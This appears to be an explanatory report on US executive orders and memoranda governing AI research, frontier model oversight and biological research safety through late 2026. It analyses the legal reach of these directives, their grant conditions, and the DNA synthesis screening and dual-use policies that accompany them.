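# Executive directives on responsible AI research and development, and how they shape frontier AI safety

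## What an executive directive is and what it can compel

An executive directive is a written instruction to public agencies from a head of government or a central office such as a budget ministry, issued without a new law. Governments use directives to steer spending on AI research, set rules for officials who work with AI, and seek early access to the most capable commercial systems. The United States has relied on them more heavily than other governments have. But private companies build the most capable systems there, and directives go to officials, so how far a directive can change what a company does depends first on law.

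A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Because that threshold moves every few months, presidents who needed a fixed category have defined one by what a model can do. Joe Biden's Executive Order (EO) 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. A model that fit this description was covered even if it had safeguards. Donald Trump's EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", which is a model that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates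 because of its advanced cyber capabilities. A model could therefore be at the frontier in biology and still fall outside the 2026 category.

Frontier safety practice is what leading developers do to limit severe harm. They test models for dangerous capabilities, build safeguards, protect model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs) from theft, report incidents and publish safety policies.

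### The instruments

An executive order is a numbered directive that the US president signs and usually publishes in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. George Washington issued one of the first when he asked his department heads for an account of their affairs. Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives a general definition of the term, according to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report (Richards, 2021). A presidential memorandum serves much the same purpose with less formality, and the president has to publish it only after deciding that it has general applicability and legal effect. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in 2000 that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance rather than its title.

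A national security memorandum is a presidential directive to defence and intelligence agencies, sometimes partly classified. The current one on AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its text is public except for an annex that Trump ordered officials to write in secret within 90 days.

Offices and departments under the president issue other instruments. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that turn an order or a law into duties for agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21 contains the main rules for civilian agencies that use AI. An agency directive is an instruction from a department, usually to its own staff, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. A few agency directives apply outside the department that issues them. For example, the Department of Homeland Security issues "binding operational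 directives" on cybersecurity to civilian agencies generally.

Three other instruments serve as comparisons. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it can bind private parties and set penalties. A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under authority from a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. It can also bind private parties. A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that no law requires a company to follow, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One instrument often leads to the creation of another. In EO 14110, Biden required the commerce secretary to produce, through NIST and within 270 days, guidelines for developing and testing AI safely, but developers did not have to follow them.

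### Where the president's power comes from

A directive has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power Congress has delegated. Article II makes the president commander in chief and gives the office the lead in foreign affairs. According to Richards, most orders on domestic matters draw on a statute rather than on the Constitution alone.

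The Defense Production Act shows how such a delegation works. In it, Congress authorised the president to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and to require firms to put defence contracts ahead of other business. Trump used the Act in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, and Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. Congress also barred the president from using the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met.

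Courts test disputed claims of presidential power with a framework from the Korean War. In 1952 Harry Truman, facing a steelworkers' strike, ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills. The mill owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion treated the seizure as lawmaking, which belongs to Congress. Later courts have leaned more on a concurring opinion, Jackson (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which sorts presidential acts into three categories:

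1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Presidential authority is then "at its maximum".
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president can rely only on independent powers, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share authority or where its distribution is uncertain.
3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then "at its lowest ebb", because only the president's own constitutional powers remain, minus any that Congress holds over the subject.

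Suppose a president orders every AI developer to obtain a licence from the Commerce Department before releasing a model. If a statute authorised licensing, the order would have a strong legal basis, and a court would mainly consider whether it stayed within the statute's terms. A broadly worded statute can give the president wide discretion. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry to the United States under an immigration law that let the president decide whom to exclude, for how long and on what conditions. Congress cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids, however, so developers could still argue, for instance, that requiring a licence to publish a model restricts speech.

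If Congress had been silent, the president would need an independent power. Congressional silence can sometimes support a claim to one. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a president's power to reserve public land without a specific statute, partly because Congress had acquiesced in at least 252 earlier orders of that kind. AI licensing orders have no such history. A president could argue from military command or foreign affairs, and the argument might have some force for a few models with obvious military uses. It would be much harder to extend to every developer, including start-ups that make software such as appointment schedulers.

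If Congress had considered licences, rejected them, and required developers to publish safety plans instead, a general licensing order would resemble Truman's order. Congress had rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes in 1947, and Truman used none of the other procedures it had provided for taking over property. The licensing order would very probably fail in that case, and it would probably also fail if Congress had said nothing about licences.

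Trump disclaimed any such attempt in EO 14409, whose section on frontier models includes a clause ruling out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A later president could delete the clause but would still lack the power to impose such a requirement.

### Whom a directive can reach

Agencies must obey a lawful directive. The clearest AI example is the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order of 29 September that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump told agencies to use the term in official communications, while technology executives signed a separate accord. The order could not amend the statute that defines "artificial intelligence" for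 federal purposes, which Biden and Trump had both relied on for their definitions.

Executive directives have limits even within government. Biden's EO 14110, for example, defined "agency" to exclude independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. A directive also cannot give an agency a power it lacks under statute.

Executive directives can reach recipients of federal grants and contracts through the conditions those recipients accept, because a president can tell agencies which terms to seek. In NSPM-11, Trump instructed national security agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no supplier can disable or materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate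 Deployment of AI*, 2026).

Courts have also struck down conditions that presidents attached to federal money. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down Trump's order denying federal grants to "sanctuary" cities, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. The court reasoned that Congress holds the spending power and had not authorized the president to add that condition. In 1996 another appeals court invalidated an order that barred federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers. A condition on public money therefore needs its own legal basis, and a company that can do without the money can refuse the condition.

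A president can compel other private firms only through a power that a statute already grants, often by telling an official how to use it. In EO 14409, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That changed the Justice Department's priorities but created no new crime, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Without such a power, the president can only ask firms to cooperate. The same order provides for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government early access to covered models. The order states no consequence for refusing, and Arnold & Porter sees room for agencies to create incentives.

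A firm that thinks a directive is unlawful usually sues the officials who carry it out. The president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most challenges to federal agencies, but a firm can use the Act to sue an agency that implements an order.

### Closing clauses and revocation

Modern directives end with nearly identical paragraphs. Those in EO 14409 and NSPM-11 match almost word for word, and they have practical effects.

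Under the first of these paragraphs, the directive does not impair the legal authority of an agency or its head, or the budget functions of OMB's director. The second requires officials to implement the directive "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". A statute therefore overrides any task that would break it, and a task can wait indefinitely if Congress has provided no money for it. For example, Trump ordered an AI test range in NSPM-11, but a president cannot appropriate the money for it.

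Under the last standard clause, the directive creates no right that a party could enforce against the government in court. If the agencies responsible for the voluntary framework in EO 14409 missed their 60-day deadline, neither a safety group nor an AI company could sue under the order to make them finish. An illegal order can still be challenged in court, because the challenger relies on the Constitution or a statute rather than the order.

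Directives remain in force after a president leaves office, until a court strikes them down or a later president changes or revokes them. A new president can normally change or revoke one at once, without asking Congress. Richards gives the example of an order that made federal contractors post notices telling workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. EO 14110 lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

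Some directives survive because nobody has reason to contest them. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) traces the Committee on National Security Systems to a national security directive of 1990. Trump gave this interagency body a cyber-defence task in EO 14409. Revoking an order also doesn't automatically undo everything that agencies did under it. When Obama revoked two of Bush's orders on rulemaking, he also had to tell agencies to rescind the rules and guidelines that implemented them.

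Congress can make a directive more durable by writing its terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions orders against Russia. It can also nullify an order that rests on delegated power, or refuse to fund it. Congress rarely repeals an order outright, because a president who wants to keep it can veto the bill. One study Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified less than 4% of executive orders.

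### The main US directives, 2019 to 2026

The White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists Trump's AI orders up to June 2026. The table adds Biden's main directives, OMB's 2025 memorandum, NSPM-11 and the September 2026 order, and omits a few minor items.

| Date | Directive | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2019 | EO, Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence | Made AI a priority for federal research agencies |
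| 3 December 2020 | EO, Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government | Set principles for agencies' own use of AI |
| 30 October 2023 | EO 14110 | Assigned safety, research and civil rights tasks across government, with a reporting duty for some developers |
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 | Set AI policy for defence and intelligence agencies |
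| 20 January 2025 | EO, Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions | Revoked EO 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | EO 14179 | Started a review of what agencies had done under EO 14110 |
| April 2025 | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Set governance rules for civilian agencies' use of AI |
| 23 April 2025 | EO, Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth | Promoted AI teaching in schools |
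| 23 July 2025 | Three EOs | Promoted AI exports, restricted ideological bias in AI that agencies buy, and sped up data-centre permits |
| 24 November 2025 | EO 14363 | Launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research |
| 11 December 2025 | EO, Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence | Challenged state AI laws in favour of a single national policy |
| 2 June 2026 | EO 14409 | Ordered a voluntary framework for government access to models before release |
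| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | Replaced National Security Memorandum 25 and pressed for faster military and intelligence use of AI |
| 29 September 2026 | EO, Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence | Changed the government's preferred term for AI |

### Six tests for comparing instruments

A directive, a statute and a voluntary standard can all include the same measure, such as a dangerous-capability test before release. Six criteria distinguish the three.

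- Who is bound? An instrument may bind agencies, companies that take public money, every developer, or nobody.
- Speed. A president can sign an order as soon as a draft is ready. Drafts commonly go through three rounds of comments inside government, but no law requires the consultation.
- Penalty. A developer that ignores the instrument might face a fine or prosecution, lose a contract, suffer some embarrassment, or face no consequence at all.
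- Durability. This covers how easily a successor, a legislature or the company itself can withdraw the commitment, and how much of the resulting practice would survive.
- Openness to scrutiny. Outsiders can read a published order and comment on a draft regulation. They cannot check the classified benchmarks that determine which models EO 14409 covers.
- Access to expertise. Much of the knowledge needed to judge a frontier model sits inside the companies that build them, so it matters whether the people who write and apply the rules can draw on it without depending on those companies' own account of the risks.

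## What directives on AI research and development contain

A president can tell research agencies what to study, who should get computing time, which guidance to write and how to protect the results. Trump issued the first executive order devoted to AI research, EO 13859, in February 2019. The main later texts are Biden's EO 14110, Trump's EO 14179 and the action plan that followed it, the Genesis Mission order of November 2025, and EO 14434 of September 2026. The table gives one example of each main type of instruction.

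| Type | Instruction | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priority | "consider AI as an agency R&D priority" (EO 13859) | Agencies that fund or carry out research | Every budget from fiscal 2020 |
| Computing access | "launch a pilot program" (EO 14110) | National Science Foundation (NSF) | 90 days |
| Guidelines | "establish guidelines and best practices" (EO 14110) | Commerce Department, through NIST | 270 days |
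| Safety research | "develop tools to evaluate AI capabilities" (EO 14110) | Energy Department | 270 days |
| Security condition | "stringent data access and management processes" (Genesis Mission order) | Energy Department | None |
| Definition | Submit a draft legal definition of "super intelligence" (EO 14434) | President's science adviser | 60 days |

### Research priorities

EO 13859 provided no funding for the AI research and development it instructed agencies to prioritise. Agencies had to consider this priority when they drafted budget requests. Within 90 days of each year's appropriations, they also had to identify the programmes it covered and estimate the spending on each. A supplement to the president's budget put the first total, for non-defence research in fiscal 2020, at about $974 million.

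Presidents usually pass such priorities on through an annual memorandum from OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which agencies receive before they finish their budget requests. AI and quantum computing came first in the fiscal 2027 memorandum, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). Congress then decides what to fund.

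A high ranking does not guarantee more money for research on AI itself. In its fiscal 2026 request, NSF proposed raising AI spending in its biology directorate from $20 million in 2024 to $50 million, and cutting it in its computer science directorate from $342 million to $285 million. The computer science budget tends to fund work on how AI systems function and fail. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan accused the administration of giving NSF sweeping new tasks while gutting it. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the government made this pledge in July 2026, but that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

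The National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan lists the research topics. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies, first published it in October 2016, under Barack Obama. Two of the plan's seven strategies were to understand AI's ethical, legal and societal implications and to make AI systems safe and secure. The council called for safety research on systems that might one day rewrite their own software. It wanted ways to check that such systems still pursued their designers' goals, to confine them during testing, and to have them infer what their users value.

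Later administrations kept all seven strategies and added two. Trump's council added partnerships with industry in June 2019, and Biden's added international collaboration in May 2023. The 2023 plan also listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, among the long-term dangers. But the plans left each agency to set its own agenda and gave no agency a budget for safety.

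The law requires the government to update the plan at least every three years, so the next one was due around May 2026. The White House invited public comments on it in spring 2025, but the plan had apparently not appeared by August 2026. Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, probably meaning this one.

### Computing and grants

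Academic researchers can rarely afford the computing power that AI companies use. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to narrow this gap by pooling computers, data and models from agencies and companies. In EO 14110, Biden gave other agencies 45 days to tell NSF what they could contribute. NSF launched a NAIRR pilot on schedule in January 2024, and the pilot's first call for projects favoured work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

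The NAIRR pilot continued after Biden's order ended. In July 2025 Trump's administration proposed "a lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability", according to the archived text in ETO's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). By August 2026 NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 agencies and 28 private contributors, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Congress had commissioned the design for NAIRR in a 2020 law, so the programme never depended on Biden's order alone.

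Both presidents also used NSF's National AI Research Institutes, which are multi-year university centres. Biden ordered at least four more within 540 days, in addition to the existing 25. After Trump's plan appeared, NSF's chief of staff promised new institutes to carry it out (Stone, in *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*), and within days the agency announced $100 million for five institutes and a coordinating hub. NSF has since announced a $400 million network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely, with $380 million of the money coming from NSF itself.

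### Guidelines for developers

Biden gave NIST his longest list of writing tasks. To promote "consensus industry standards", he asked in section 4.1 of EO 14110 for a generative AI companion to NIST's risk framework, secure software practices for AI developers, benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities, and guidelines for red-teaming. Red-teaming is a structured attempt to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it.

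NIST published the generative AI companion on 26 July 2024, the last day allowed, along with the secure software guidance. The companion covered 12 risks and more than 200 actions that developers could take. NIST released the guidance most relevant to frontier developers, on preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models, only as a draft, and had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order six months later. The revocation left the finished documents in place but ended the instruction to complete the rest.

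An agency can later rescind guidance it issued under a directive. Biden told the Patent and Trademark Office to explain within 120 days how inventorship works when AI contributes to an invention. The office issued its guidance in February 2024, then rescinded and replaced it in November 2025.

Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy on models whose weights anyone can download, which lets users remove safeguards. In July 2024 the department advised monitoring the risks but not restricting such models yet. A year later, the Trump administration went further and made encouraging open-weight AI one of the headings of its plan. Its support may have limits, because Stan found no mention of open weights in the White House's 24-page *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which lists the technologies in which the United States intends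 to lead.

### Safety research

EO 14110 gave its most specific safety research task to the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Biden told the department to build tools to test whether a model's outputs might contribute to nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats, and to develop guardrails against them. The tools had to handle "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities". A test designed only for current models could be obsolete by the time the department finished it. The order also told the department to consult AI companies and outside evaluators.

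Trump's EO 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), by contrast, contains no safety research task. It set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three White House advisers 180 days to submit an action plan. The White House published the result, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. It has 103 recommendations, including a group on "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness". Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. Control researchers look for ways to keep a system within set limits, and robustness is the ability to perform reliably under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.

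The White House gave military reasons for this work. According to a passage of the plan quoted by Breaking Defense, developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The White House therefore proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. It also proposed hackathons in which outside experts would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

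The *AI Action Plan* recommended that the Energy Department and NSF invest in places to test AI in sectors such as farming, transport and health care, and that agencies and researchers meet at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods. These items would have fitted easily into the 2016 research plan, and the White House wanted the next research plan to prioritize interpretability, control and robustness. But the recommendations have no budgets or fixed deadlines that would let an outsider say an agency had failed.

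As of 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center counted seven recommendations as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. It counted a recommendation as complete if the government had published the administrative output the recommendation called for, which is a modest standard. The centre found that departments had the strongest record on recommendations they could complete by issuing a document.

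On the public record, evaluation has advanced further than interpretability. CAISI has published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a published preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results. The Center's written account describes no DARPA interpretability programme, although one may be among the items it could not verify.

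### Data and security in the Genesis Mission

Trump gave the Energy Department a much larger research task in November 2025. The Genesis Mission is a plan to speed up science by connecting the department's supercomputers, federal datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories in a single platform. Trump compared its ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission*, set the energy secretary a series of deadlines:

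- 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors
- 90 days to identify the computing resources available
- 120 days to choose the first datasets and models, and to plan how to add data from universities, other agencies and approved companies
- 240 days to review laboratories where AI could direct experiments
- 270 days, or until 21 August 2026, to seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge

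The department must vet everyone who seeks access and apply uniform cybersecurity standards to outside collaborators, who must also comply with classification, privacy and export-control rules. It must also settle who owns inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. These duties have no deadline but apply from the start of any partnership.

Frontier developers that choose to work on the platform also have to accept its access rules. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in investments for the mission and signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The order does not affect how these companies test or release their commercial models.

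Trump did not require anyone to test the platform's own models or agents for dangerous capabilities, even though the agents are meant to help run experiments and biotechnology is one of the listed fields. The secretary's annual report to the president must cover the platform's status, users, scientific results and partnerships, but it need not cover accidents or misuse. The department could add safety tests on its own initiative, and it has relevant experience from its work under EO 14110.

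Every administration's research policy has addressed security, but the meaning of the term has shifted. In the 2016 research plan, it mostly meant protecting AI systems from attack and making them behave predictably. Biden added the danger that public data might help someone build a weapon, and ordered agencies to review their datasets for it. In its August 2026 strategy, the White House emphasized protecting research from "foreign theft, diversion, and exploitation", a goal that a laboratory could fully meet while still building an unsafe model. The White House also warned that protection should not unduly slow innovation.

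### From civil rights to ideological neutrality

Fairness changed more than any other theme. In 2019 Trump's EO 13859 called for protecting "civil liberties, privacy, and American values", and the research plan that followed in June called for AI that was fair by design. Biden made "advancing equity and civil rights" one of eight principles that agencies had to follow in carrying out EO 14110. To support this, he told the health department to speed up grants under an existing programme on AI and health equity.

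Trump's second administration treated much of this as a source of bias. In EO 14179, Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The action plan recommended that NIST delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its risk framework. In EO 14365, issued in December 2025, Trump criticized a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it "may even force AI models to produce false results".

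The disagreement is partly about what accuracy means. Suppose a lender's model predicts defaults correctly on past data but rejects applicants from one group far more often. A civil rights regulator might suspect discrimination, because the past data could reflect earlier unequal treatment. Under the reasoning in Trump's order, evening out the rejections would make the model less truthful. Researchers can measure both the error rates and the gap between groups, but they can't determine from those measurements which the government should care about more.

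### Whether "responsible" means anything

Officials can rarely use the word "responsible" in a directive to decide that one project passes and another fails. Biden used it throughout EO 14110 but did not include it among the order's 33 defined terms. When he told the health department to favour grants for "responsible AI development and use", he made the instruction concrete by listing programmes, such as one on the quality of health data. He also asked his science advisers to describe the practices needed for AI to be "used responsibly for research", which left them to decide what the phrase meant.

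Other terms in the same order were specific enough to check. A developer can tell whether it has carried out red-teaming as Biden defined it, and an agency can tell whether it has reviewed a dataset for security risks. The standards task in EO 13859 used the words "reliable, robust, and trustworthy". Trump did not define those words either, but NIST could develop ways to measure reliability and robustness.

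The Genesis Mission order uses "responsible" once, to put the energy secretary in charge. Trump returned to the broader sense of the word in June 2026, in the purpose clause of EO 14409, which credits his administration with "accelerating responsible AI adoption" after removing earlier constraints on developers. The phrase does not require agencies to do anything.

### Renaming AI

Both presidents used the legal definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so it includes spam filters as well as frontier models.

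EO 14434 made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI but kept the existing definition for the time being. Agencies must switch to the new name to the "maximum extent permitted by law", but existing regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are. The name had beaten "superior intelligence" in a poll of Trump's social media followers, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. NIST soon said it was updating its communications.

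The new label, "super intelligence", could cause confusion in safety work, where "superintelligence" has long meant AI that far exceeds human ability. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, also warned of problems if federal terms diverge from those in industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

A new legal definition of AI would matter more than the name. Trump told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft one for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the current definition. Wiley expects this work to affect the laws that authorise NIST's AI standards and AI research at NSF and the Energy Department. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most advanced systems, those programmes could lose their legal basis for work on less advanced systems, unless the laws kept a separate term for them. Kratsios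 had until 28 November 2026 to produce the draft, but it does not appear to have been public by early December.

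## Ethics and safety conditions on publicly funded research

The United States applies most of its ethics and safety rules for research through the terms of federal grants. Officials wrote few of these rules with AI in mind, and the ones most closely related to frontier AI safety are about biology.

### From the White House to the laboratory

The current policy on dangerous biological research reached researchers by the usual route. Trump started the process in May 2025 with EO 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). OSTP then approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued eight days later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, told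 grantees to comply and promised detailed guidance. By the end of the month, UCLA (2026) had told its researchers about the policy.

Funding agencies make the policy binding by writing it into their contracts and grants. Each university that does relevant work must set up a review committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and name an official to certify its applications. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a project falls into a restricted category. A federal review body can audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

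A researcher who breaks the rules can lose current funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The funding agency may also treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. Grantees must also agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from someone who knowingly obtains money with a false statement. A university with hundreds of grants therefore has good reason to check that its staff comply.

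FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biology societies, describes draft NSF terms that would let the agency suspend or end an award because of "changes in priorities", so researchers could lose a grant without breaking any rule.

### Human subjects

About 20 federal departments and agencies apply a shared regulation, the Common Rule, to research with human participants that they conduct or fund. Unless a study is exempt, an institutional review board must approve it before it starts. The board checks that the risks are reasonable and that participants will give informed consent.

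A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

1. obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses or analyses them; or
2. obtains, uses, analyses or generates private information, or samples, that can readily be linked to the person.

Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording them, or that what they disclosed for one purpose would not become public.

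Most model training falls outside this definition. A team that trains a language model on published web pages does not interact with the people who wrote them, and most of the text is not private. Hospital records without identifying details also fall outside the definition. The rule exempts much secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. It also covers only systematic work meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", which excludes much product development.

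A study that tests whether a chatbot changes volunteers' political views needs review, as does training a model on identifiable patient records, unless an exemption applies. The word "generates" could also extend the review requirement to a model that infers a named person's illness from other data.

Even when a board has jurisdiction, under the Common Rule it should not take into account the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. In a study of how much a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work, for example, the board would consider the volunteers' safety and privacy, but not whether the findings might later help someone make a weapon.

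### Dual-use biology

Dual-use research is work that could be used for both good and harm. Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a policy on it in May 2024, covering experiments with listed pathogens and toxins and experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen. For computational work, the policy only encouraged institutions to oversee models that could directly enable someone to design such a pathogen or toxin.

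The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Trump signed EO 14292 the day before and gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. OSTP took more than 14 months. In the meantime, NIH ended or paused projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. About 40 projects remained suspended, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

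Under the July 2026 policy, agencies may not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, weakening a vaccine's protection and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy applies to all biological agents, not just those on a fixed list. Projects that only might produce such an outcome first need a recommendation from the federal review body.

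OSTP treated AI differently by not prohibiting "purely computational" research, including work that designs "novel forms of biological agents", unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of the computational work. OSTP also promised an interagency group on AI and biology. The group's stated task is only to "monitor advancements", though Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes it as an oversight body.

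A team can publish an AI model before it makes anything physical, and people outside the grant system can then use the model. A review that begins with laboratory work would therefore come too late to affect the model's release. One reason to begin there is that someone has to synthesize and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes.

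Scientists disagree about the policy as a whole. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that it could prove too loose or too strict. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall said the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research, as Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported.

### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Laboratories commonly order DNA from commercial suppliers, and screening these orders means checking the sequence and the customer before shipping. In EO 14110, Biden directed OSTP to write the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which relied mainly on suppliers to attest that they complied. The framework outlasted EO 14110, but in EO 14292 Trump told OSTP to revise or replace the framework.

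The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

- run every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, through screening software or services that NIST has verified
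- verify who the customer is
- report flagged orders to federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The penalties resemble those in the July policy. The White House is phasing in the duties, which take full effect in October 2027.

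*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher, warned that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gronvall pointed to older benchtop machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers may buy back but do not have to. All three were commenting on a system that NIST has yet to build, and Endy doubted that the agency would have enough money to build it quickly.

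AI also poses a problem for the screening software, which largely looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. A design tool might produce a protein that works like a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. NIST has said that current screening tools could miss such designs, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIST's new standards will matter more than the length threshold if attackers use capable design models.

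The policy does not cover private customers. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers all suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US market-access requirements could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty.

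### Generative AI in proposals and peer review

Funders' rules on generative AI protect the grant process rather than the public. Since September 2025, NIH has refused to consider applications substantially developed by AI and has capped each lead researcher at six applications a year. It had found one researcher submitting more than 40 in a single round. If NIH detects substantial AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the federal office that handles research misconduct, according to the newsletter *Grant Applications*.

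Reviewers face stricter limits on using AI than applicants do. Since 2023, NIH has barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, because a confidential proposal could end up in a company's records. NSF bars reviewers from uploading proposals to tools it has not approved, but it lets applicants use AI and encourages them to disclose it.

### What is in force in late 2026

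| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Reach into AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | In force | Studies that interact with people or use their identifiable private data |
| 2024 dual-use policy | Replaced in July 2026 | Had encouraged oversight of some biological models |
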